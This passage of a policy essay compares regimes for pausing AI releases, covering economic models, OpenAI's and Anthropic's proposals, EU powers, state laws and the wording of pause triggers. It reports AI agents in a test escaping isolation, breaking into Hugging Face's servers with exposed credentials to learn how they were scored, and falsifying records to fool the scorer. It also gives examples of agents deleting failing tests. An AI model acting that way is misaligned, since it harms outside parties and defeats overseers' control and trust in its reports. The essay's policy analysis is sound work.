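Here β is the weight on the second period. The later gain counts only the outcomes in which release turns out to be worthwhile, because after a bad result the regulator withdraws the system and the later gain is zero. This is the value of information again. The best size for the test group is

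*κ* × (αΛ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of *κ*, the number of users that would reveal the risk for certain. A group of *μ* users reveals it with probability (*μ*/*κ*)^α, where α is below 1. If α is one half, doubling Λ makes the best test group four times as large, until it reaches the maximum.

Economists' usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a tax equal to the harm. If the regulator collects the tax after the harm happens, and the regulator and developer agree about the risk, the developer makes the socially best choices. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too widely. Taxing the harm the regulator expects in advance would work if the regulator could adjust the tax for the developer's beliefs, including beliefs about what testing will reveal. But a developer who knew this would pretend to be more pessimistic to get a lower tax. The best simple tax per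 user has to be set for the average developer, so it will be wrong for most developers.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a direct limit on users, in two stages. The regulator first allows full release or caps the test group, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In their model, this achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. It also works when a developer's liability is capped at its revenue, a cap that weakens charges for harm already done. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of this kind of limited rollout.

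The result defines the "best" outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will be too strict. The model is also much less helpful when release is irreversible, because the testing stage drops out and the regulator allows a release if expected benefits exceed expected harms. A developer planning to publish an AI model's weights can still let people test a hosted version first.

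### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A cutoff for stopping products also changes which products developers bother to test. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society, with noisy evidence arriving over time. Testing before release costs money but hurts nobody, while evidence after release is free but a bad product does harm for as long as it is on the market.

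In one model, an ideal planner uses three cutoffs for the probability that a product is good. The planner abandons an unreleased product if the probability falls below the lowest cutoff and releases it if the probability rises above the highest. A product already on the market stays there until the probability drops below the middle cutoff. Evidence can therefore be good enough to keep a product on sale but too weak to justify releasing it. Withdrawal is permanent in this model, so the planner should be slow to order it. A pause gives up less than withdrawal if testing continues during it, so an oversight body should be willing to pause a product at a probability above the withdrawal cutoff.

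Left alone, the firm in the model would release immediately and never withdraw. Governments can change that in several ways:

- **Liability** makes the firm pay while a bad product is on the market. If the firm captures all the benefits of a good product, charging it for the full harm produces the ideal result. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes the firm abandon testing too early, release too late and withdraw too soon, so the best charge is lower than the harm.
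- **Withdrawal orders** can take a product off the market at the same point as liability would, without charging the firm in the meantime. The firm therefore has more reason to keep testing a doubtful product.
- **Approval combined with withdrawal** gives the regulator control over release, but the firm still decides how long to keep paying for tests. If approval is too hard to get, the firm may abandon a product that further testing would have shown to be good.

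Henry and colleagues find that when a good product would greatly benefit people who don't pay for it, as a vaccine does, the regulator should drop liability and set both cutoffs more leniently than the ideal planner would. The leniency is meant to keep firms testing. When those wider benefits are small, the regulator should use the ideal planner's cutoffs and add liability, which discourages firms from spending too much on testing.

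They note that real regulation somewhat resembles this. Drug makers face strict trials but rarely pay damages, while aircraft makers face lighter certification and heavy liability. This resemblance is weak evidence that the arrangement works well. The Boeing 737 MAX received its certificate 394 days after its first flight, under a system that left much of the certification work to manufacturers, and regulators later had to ground it.

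The main model also assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when the product is withdrawn. An AI model that helps someone cause a catastrophe in one afternoon doesn't fit this assumption, because liability cannot prompt the developer to withdraw it in time. Leniency to encourage testing makes more sense for slow harms that officials can catch early.

A developer may also avoid looking for danger. In Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus's *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), a firm must divert resources from product development to investigate possible harms, and the regulator can investigate only after release. The regulator cares more about consumers than about profits, which makes it too cautious. Fines, a limited budget for investigations, and a power to ban without proof only when the expected harm is very large can correct this.

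Those corrections leave the firm with no reason to investigate. When the expected harm is modest, evidence of harm can only lead to fines. When the expected harm is large, evidence might prevent a ban, but the fine then takes all the profit. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that to get firms to investigate, a government has to accept some worse decisions later, for example by allowing bans without proof even when the expected harm is small. Their model covers products that firms can't easily modify. AI developers can often retrain a model or add safeguards, so they have some reason to look for problems early. But a law could still discourage them by punishing every problem they report.

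### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The most common problem is disagreement about *p*. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of danger at 0.5% and another at 15%. The threshold for the full pause in the invented example is 4.8%, so the decision depends on which group the body believes, and averaging the estimates hides that. The calculation still shows whether the disagreement matters. If the estimates ran from 8% to 15%, every expert would support at least the narrower order, and the body could stop arguing about the exact figure.

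The accuracy of a test is often just as uncertain. To know that a test catches 80% of dangerous models, someone has to try it on models already known to be dangerous, and for the worst harms there are few or none. If it actually caught only 40%, a pass would lower the chance of danger from 3% to about 2%, instead of to 0.7%.

Officials may also misjudge *C*. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the Food and Drug Administration gives far too much weight to harms from drugs it approves compared with harms from drugs it holds back, partly to avoid blame. A body with the same habit could apply the formula correctly and still pause too much because its value for *C* understated the harm of delay.

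Extreme losses cause a different problem. If *H* in the invented example were $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 20,000. A model that started at 3% would have to pass the test five times in a row to get below that, and the test's errors would have to be independent. With a large enough *H*, no realistic amount of testing would clear a model. The result then depends almost entirely on tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Someone could also push the threshold back up by imagining an enormous benefit that a delay might forfeit.

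A calculation of expected losses also gives the same value to a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion and a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would pay more than $10 billion to avoid the gamble, especially if the loss were irreversible. For catastrophic harms, it is therefore better to first assess whether the route to harm is credible and how much of the harm a pause would avert, and then use the formula to check whether a cheaper order would do nearly as well.

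Officials can also misapply the formula when a pause produces neither information nor a fix. Suppose a body holds a model for 90 days, but nobody tests it or improves its safeguards, and the developer then releases it with the same chance of danger. The pause has postponed the harm but averted almost none of it, so *r* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. An official who counts all the postponed harm as averted will get a much lower threshold, order the pause anyway, and be able to justify every renewal the same way.

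Officials have their own reasons to limit or delay approval. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions others will evaluate later, when they know more. When a product's qualities are uncertain, this regulator limits or delays approval even if no new information is on the way.

Sometimes the missing evidence can come only from use. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine activities whose effects become clearer only after they begin, when they are hard to undo. Their main example is a merger, whose full effect on competition can't be seen until the companies have combined. For a product like this, a complete pause cuts off the evidence the body is waiting for, while a small release that the developer can reverse would produce some.

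## Approval before release, or a power to stop releases

However high a legislature sets the bar for stopping a product, the oversight body will need weeks to reach some decisions. The legislature must therefore decide whether the developer may release the product in the meantime. An approval regime prohibits release until the body approves it, while a stop-order regime allows release unless the body orders the developer to stop.

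The US Food and Drug Administration uses both rules. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends the agency its plans, and may usually start 30 days later unless the agency puts the trial on hold. To sell the drug, the company needs approval, and must wait for it even if the agency is late. The stricter rule applies when the drug is about to go from a limited number of closely watched volunteers to anyone with a prescription.

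OpenAI has proposed a hybrid for AI, in which the developer must hand over a model for testing but may release it if the evaluator misses a deadline.

### What happens when releases come weeks apart

Under an approval regime, delay hurts developers and their customers, even when the body causes it by being short of staff. If the body can only issue stop orders, the public bears the risk while officials gather facts, and the developer loses nothing. The choice of regime also affects how quickly the body gets evidence, because a developer who needs approval has every reason to answer questions promptly, while one whose model is already on sale may prefer to take its time.

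In a hypothetical example, five developers each finish a new model every ten weeks, so a model arrives every two weeks on average. The oversight body has two teams of evaluators, and each team needs six weeks to test a model. In the long run, they can test only two out of every three models.

| Default | What happens with two teams | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The queue keeps growing, and after a year a new model waits six months for its test to begin | Developers and their customers |
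| Mandatory testing, with release allowed after eight weeks | One model in three goes out without a finished test | The public |
| Stop orders only | No model waits, and officials test the two-thirds that worry them most | The public, if officials choose badly |

A third team would let the body keep pace, but would leave no spare capacity if a test overran. An approval body therefore needs enough testers for its busiest months. The hybrid needs as many, or the testing requirement will mostly go unmet. A stop-order body can manage with fewer testers, but it also needs investigators who can find out what companies are doing and lawyers who can prepare a case in days.

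### OpenAI's deadline rule

OpenAI proposes the hybrid in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2. The most capable models would have to go through evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, before public release. This requirement would start once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, within a period fixed by statute. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty."

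The deadline matters less than it first appears, because the proposal gives CAISI no power to block or pause a release, even if it finishes on time and finds something alarming. CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide what to do, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. In 2023, OpenAI had advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

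In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated copy of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) compares CAISI's role to that of a "well-funded government red team," which attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Khan thinks publicity before a release and liability after it would be workable for most risks. But neither prevents a catastrophe, and the deadline makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. Khan also credits the design for not putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

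An extension would help if three developers happened to submit models in the same week, but it would not fix a permanent shortage. In the example above, extending the deadline from eight weeks to fourteen would postpone the first missed deadline, but after that one model in three would again be released without a finished test.

Any deadline also gives developers a reason to delay access, so it should start running only when evaluators have the working model and the documents they need. The law must also say when an update counts as a new model, and OpenAI proposes thresholds for this. Without them, a company that changes its model every week could fill the queue, or avoid testing by calling each new model an update.

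Congress could keep the deadline but let an alarming result that arrives before then stop the release, much as the Food and Drug Administration can stop a drug trial before it starts. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Anthropic proposed a tougher system, modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail testing.

Both companies' proposals depend on tests that do not fully exist yet. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure either loss of control or progress toward AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI's blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI was ready, neither the states nor the federal government would have working rules for a time.

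### The case for vetting before release

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator judge whether each new frontier model is safe to release before it goes public. A model that failed would stay off the market. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get to use new models first, and any decision to block a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Sexton argues that the present voluntary system lets developers withdraw whenever they like and leaves the government to improvise, as it did with its June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5.

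Sexton also identifies a gap in the FRONTIER Act. Under that bill, a licensed private assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. But no official has to decide whether to block a model before its public release, so a dangerous one could be released without any official considering the question. A law could address this weakness of stop-order regimes without creating a full approval regime. It could require a named official to review the test results and record a decision by a fixed date, with release allowed if the official misses the deadline.

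American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The government tests some vehicles afterwards and can order recalls, so cars are an example of a stop-order regime. They therefore don't help the argument in Sexton's memo, which lists them with medicines and nuclear technology as products that the United States vets before they reach the public.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes a "pre-deployment pause authority." Regulators could test a model before its release and hold it back if its abilities exceeded thresholds they had set in advance, but they would have no authority over the company's own training, testing or refinement. The article bases its argument on Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. No regulator could have required that restriction, and the next company might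 not restrict its model or might publish the weights.

That limit protects research, but it would also put internal tests like OpenAI's July evaluation outside the oversight body's authority. The article is inconsistent about the limit, since it suggests that governments could license large training runs, which would interfere with training.

### The case against, and some replies

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro rejects the comparison with medicines and argues that AI models are information products, closer to publications. American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. This argument is fairly persuasive for a model that writes essays, and an American approval law might well face a court challenge on these grounds. The argument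 is less persuasive for an agent that can break into another company's computers, because breaking in is conduct rather than speech.

Castro's second objection is delay. Developers often work in cycles of months, while the Federal Aviation Administration's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Sexton concedes that agencies can be very slow, citing a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. But these examples come from systems in which the applicant must wait for approval. A legislature can instead let applicants proceed unless the agency objects by a deadline, as the 30-day rule for drug trials does. Whether the agency can do a decent review in that time depends on its staff and tests.

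Castro's point about foreign and open-weight models is harder to answer. American companies would have to comply while developers elsewhere kept working, and Americans could download the results. A country can apply its rules to foreign companies that sell there, but it has little control over files on a foreign website. Access to those files lowers *r*, the share of harm that a pause averts in the earlier formula. A three-month hold still gives defenders time to fix the flaws that the new model can find if the nearest open-weight rival is six months behind, but it achieves very little if the rival is two weeks behind.

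Castro would rather improve software security directly, because attackers already exploit old flaws without advanced AI. This is sensible, but repairs take time, which a short hold or a staged release can provide. Anthropic staged the release of Mythos, giving it first to companies that run critical infrastructure so they could strengthen their systems.

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026), of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, worries that a power to approve releases could extend beyond safety. Loesel describes how China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, then extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services the next year. Officials then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety, which turned registration into licensing.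 Loesel expects an American government to be tempted in the same way, because a company whose revenue depends on approval will agree to a lot to get it.

China's political system makes it an imperfect guide to what Washington would do, but the mechanism Loesel describes could work anywhere that officials can delay a product indefinitely without giving a reason. This is a good argument against open-ended approval, but a weaker one against a test with published criteria and a deadline after which the developer may proceed, because officials then gain no leverage by doing nothing.

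Castro and Loesel prefer voluntary testing at CAISI. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all had agreements for testing before release, according to CSIS. Voluntary testing is quick to arrange and already produces evidence. But a company that expects a bad result is the most likely to drop out, and CAISI has no power to act on a bad result.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

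The European Union already has a stop-order regime for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under its AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing one. They must also assess and reduce the risks, but they do not need permission to release the model.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article uses the word "request," but a developer that refuses risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

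Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern." A withdrawal or recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate," and the article sets no end date for either. It is odd that the heavier measure has the vaguer test, though EU law's general requirement of proportionality would still restrain the Commission.

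The Commission's AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer before any request. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers when those fall short.

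According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), these powers took effect on August 2, 2026, but models on the market before the underlying duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

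The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The power to demand answers is valuable in itself. Before the office had that power, the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, and Anthropic agreed only in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

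On September 11, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). There is no public sign that it had used that power by early December. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped from tests and attacked outside organizations. The Commission was still assessing their replies on December 6, and formal proceedings might open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

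OpenAI had disclosed its incident in July, so more than four months had passed without a formal investigation. Part of the reason may be legal. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Act exempts research and that lawyers question whether it covers a model still in testing. But the AI Office had also found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had to ask again. If a released model were doing harm, people would be exposed to it during every round of questions.

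### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have chosen to require disclosure rather than approval before release or a power to stop releases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, by the time they release each new frontier model, a report on it that summarizes their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

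New York came closer to restricting releases. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behavior. The amended version Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 removed both this prohibition and a required annual audit by an outside firm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Even the original prohibition would not have required approval before release, because companies would have judged their own models first and faced penalties if they got it wrong.

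The amended law takes effect in January 2027. It is similar to California's but gives companies only 72 hours to report most critical incidents. Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement currently covers company names, addresses, owners and contacts, not model safety, though someone with Loesel's worries might see the requirement as the start of a license.

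Illinois went further on outside checks. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit of this kind can show whether a company follows its own safety framework, but it does not determine whether a particular model should be released.

CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals have failed while milder ones have become law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. This pattern is better evidence of what companies will tolerate than of which default is safer. The incident reports are still useful, because a future body with the power to stop releases would need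 them to know when to act.

### When each default makes sense

Approval before release suits releases that nobody can take back. The clearest case in AI is publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The body also needs a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones reasonably well, and enough staff to run it on time. Without these, reviewers who are afraid of approving the wrong model will delay their decisions, in effect imposing a moratorium that legislators did not vote for.

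A stop-order regime is better when the developer can switch the product off and any harm is likely to be small at first and quickly visible. A hosted model that only a few hundred vetted customers can use fits this description. Companies must report problems within days, and the body must be able to act on those reports almost as fast. The EU has the legal power to act but has not yet shown that it can do so that quickly.

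Mandatory testing with a deadline suits broad releases of hosted models if the tests take a predictable time and a few weeks' delay does little harm. The evaluator should be able to block the release if it finds serious danger before the deadline. If an untested release could be catastrophic and testing isn't finished by the deadline, the evaluator should get one short extension. A named official should then decide whether the release can go ahead, and should have to give reasons.

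One law can use different defaults for different releases, as American drug law does. Congress could require permission to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, and a test with a deadline before a hosted model goes to the general public. Small vetted trials could go ahead unless the body stopped them. This would also shorten the queue. In the earlier example, two teams would be just enough to keep up if one submission in three were a small trial or a minor update that needed no advance test.

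## Writing the conditions that allow a pause

Whichever default a legislature chooses, the law has to define the trigger, meaning the facts officials must show before they can stop a product. If the trigger is too narrow, the body could see a danger growing and have no authority to act. A trigger that is too broad lets the body stop almost anything and leaves developers unable to tell how to avoid a pause.

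### The parts of a trigger

A trigger can set a requirement for any of the following:

- the size of the harm, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage;
- its likelihood;
- its imminence, meaning how soon it would happen;
- the model's own contribution, compared with what people could do without it;
- the quality of the evidence for all of this.

The likelihood of a harm is easy to confuse with the quality of the evidence for it. A body might have excellent evidence that a danger has a 2% chance of happening, or only a single anonymous tip that disaster is certain. If a law requires "clear evidence of catastrophe", officials can't tell whether they must be sure that the harm will happen or only that the risk exists. Likelihood is also different from imminence, because a harm can be almost certain to happen within twenty years but very unlikely to happen this month.

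Each requirement protects developers from a careless order but also gives their lawyers something to contest. Officials may never meet five demanding requirements in time.

### What the bills require

The table compares the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, as described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026). None was law in early December 2026.

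| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but no minimum for concealment, loss of control or resisting shutdown | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Likelihood and timing | A foreseeable and material risk that is present or impending | The incident has already occurred | An imminent threat |
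| Route | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes by the model, or escape from control | Unintended conduct, concealment, loss of control or resisting shutdown | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control |

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," which is less strict than it sounds. Read literally, only the risk has to be present, and the harm could be years away. A judge might well reject that reading, since "imminent" would then exclude almost nothing. The bill also doesn't quantify "material", so one Secretary of Commerce could act on a 1% chance of catastrophe while another waited for 30%.

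The FRONTIER Act addresses the model's own contribution in two places that don't quite match. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available." A separate exclusion covers information available in similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can't use the exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers, though it could perhaps rely on the first phrase if anyone may download the rival's model. The exclusion also covers only information. It doesn't cover help that a library can't provide, such as reading an amateur's lab notes and working out why an experiment failed, even if every fact the model uses is in a textbook.

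The harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped a thousand fraudsters steal $2 million each, the total would be twice the bill's threshold, but each theft would fall far below it. The kind of damage matters too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and the insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. Much of that was lost business. Similar losses from an AI model's unintended conduct would easily count as "economic damages" under the AI Kill Switch Act, but lawyers could argue for months over whether they counted as damage to property under the FRONTIER Act.

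The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to put the finding and its factual basis in writing. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, the finding must include an assessment that applies them. A provisional order, the short emergency version, needs only a preliminary determination. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill doesn't define that phrase.

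The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident "has occurred," so a test showing that a model could help kill thousands of people would not be enough. Yet some covered incidents involve no harm. Loss of control includes cases where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished arguably does that. The bill requires the response to be proportionate, which reduces the risk of overreaction to fairly trivial incidents, but officials still could not act on a grave danger before an incident occurs.

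The SAFE AI Act outline and the Senate negotiators' draft were too incomplete to compare.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started a series of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of AI agents meant to work in isolation. Some had tasks that were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). On July 10, one agent found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

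Hugging Face detected an intrusion and began containing it before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 21.

TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* suggests that the break-in might not have qualified for a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the bill exempts events during "red-teaming or other structured testing." The break-in still helped build support for the bill, and lawmakers cited it when they announced the bill on July 23. However, Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated July 13, before either company's disclosure, so the exemption was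 probably not written with this case in mind.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment." The environment was no longer controlled once agents were running code on another company's servers, so the red-teaming half of the exemption should not apply. Whether the other half applies is harder to decide, because the bill never defines "other structured testing." OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking its test throughout and still trying to pass it. Hugging Face could answer that it had never agreed to be part of a test.

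Hugging Face would have the better argument. The reason for a testing exemption is to let developers look for bad behavior without fearing that every discovery will bring an order, and that reason no longer applies when outsiders are exposed to the behavior. Nobody should have to settle this during an emergency, so Congress could add a sentence ending the exemption as soon as a system reaches computers or people outside the agreed test.

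The concealment clause raises a similar question. The agents looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the falsification targeted the automated scorer rather than people. A scorer may not be a "monitoring mechanism" under the bill, but human monitors read the same transcripts.

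The incident easily meets the FRONTIER Act's criteria for how harm must come about, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and had escaped their developer's control. But the known damage, an intrusion into one company's systems, falls far short of the Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

But the FRONTIER Act's standard is risk, so a Secretary could argue that the next escape might be much worse. Hundreds of agents had cooperated for days against a real company, and many other organizations rely on the software it hosts. On the other hand, the agents were seeking information about a test and showed little sign of trying to destroy anything. The case for an order would have been strongest on July 11 and 12, while the attack was under way, but Hugging Face did not yet know who was attacking it. By July 21, OpenAI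 could say that the attack was over. The Secretary would then have had to show that further tests or internal use posed a present or impending risk of catastrophe, which would have been much harder.

Anthropic's draft has nearly the same harm threshold and also requires imminence, so it would probably give the same result, although a judge would decide instead of the Secretary.

The FRONTIER Act treats loss of control as an incident that developers must report, even when it harms nobody. Under the bill, the government would have learned of the escape but could not have ordered a pause on that ground alone. According to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containment after the break-in. In Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI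 models* (2026), Trahan warned that the attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. One of the three investigators went further in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Nobody can know that, but allowing a pause only after an escape causes a catastrophe would waste the warnings from earlier escapes.

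The break-in also shows how long it can take to gather good evidence. METR, the evaluation group where two of the investigators work, wants inquiries into such incidents to establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and whether particular training runs caused the behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack. If the law had required officials to explain the behavior before acting, they could not have acted during those weeks.

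### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it. On November 7, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for responding to this problem to the flight manual.

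An FAA analysis dated December 3, which a House committee released a year later, estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The estimate assumed that the fleet would grow to around 4,800 planes and that 99 crews in 100 would handle the malfunction correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying with the new instructions while Boeing rewrote the software.

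On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union followed on March 12. That evening the FAA said it still had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the plane on March 13, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that pointed to a link with the first crash. The order stayed in force for 20 months.

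Fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes that each fly for 30 years works out to one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. About 350 planes were in service that winter. At that rate, the chance of another crash between the December analysis and March 10 was only about 1%. An official who could act only against an imminent crash would have let the planes fly because that chance was so low, even though fifteen crashes sounds like an overwhelming case for grounding them.

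The FAA's estimate also deserved more suspicion. When the Lion Air plane crashed, the MAX fleet had flown less than 200 plane-years in total. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was at most about 2%. The estimate could still have been right, but this was a good reason to check the assumption about pilots before relying on it.

The FAA can issue a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other planes of the same design. It had already made that finding in November, so a narrow legal trigger was not what stopped it. Different statutory wording would not have corrected the estimate or made officials more willing to ground a popular American plane. The case does show how an "imminent" test can go wrong, because the danger was present all winter but the chance of a crash on any particular day was always tiny.

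### Why "credible risk" is too broad

Replacing "imminent" with "credible" would solve that problem but create another. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the phrase "credible risk of a covered incident" in a set of graduated controls, such as slowing a model down or switching off one of its abilities, that the government would have to consider requiring of companies. The Act does not use the phrase as the trigger for a government order.

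The phrase would cover almost every AI agent if it were used as a trigger for a pause. Suppose customers give a coding agent a million tasks a day, and in one task in a million it cheats in a way that counts as pursuing an unintended goal. A covered incident would then happen about once a day, so the risk of one is certainly credible. The same is true of every competing agent. Officials could choose whom to pause, and developers would have no way to protect their products from a pause order.

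Naming facts that officials can check is more useful than raising the harm threshold for a pause. A higher threshold helps only a little, because people can plausibly describe how almost any capable model could contribute to a catastrophe. Adding "substantiated" or "serious" would mostly shift the argument to what those words mean.

### Two grounds that officials can check

One ground for a pause is a measured capability without matching safeguards. Suppose testers ask amateurs to carry out a harmless laboratory task that uses the same skills as growing a dangerous virus. With the model's help, 40% succeed, compared with 5% of those using the internet alone. The developer says the released version will refuse such requests, but a second group of testers gets around the refusals in two hours. The release would be reckless, even though it would be hard to call the harm imminent when nobody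 knows of any would-be attacker.

The body can gather this evidence before anyone gets hurt, and the developer can avoid a pause by improving the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would already make large developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them. But even if a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, the Secretary could issue an order only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

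The weakness of threshold conditions is that somebody has to choose the tests. Developers will train toward any test whose details they know, and a score may be a poor guide to what an attacker could do in practice. An oversight body could publish the thresholds while keeping the exact questions secret, and revise both regularly. It should also count a missing result against the developer once a test is due. Otherwise, a company that expected to cross the threshold would have a reason not to run the test.

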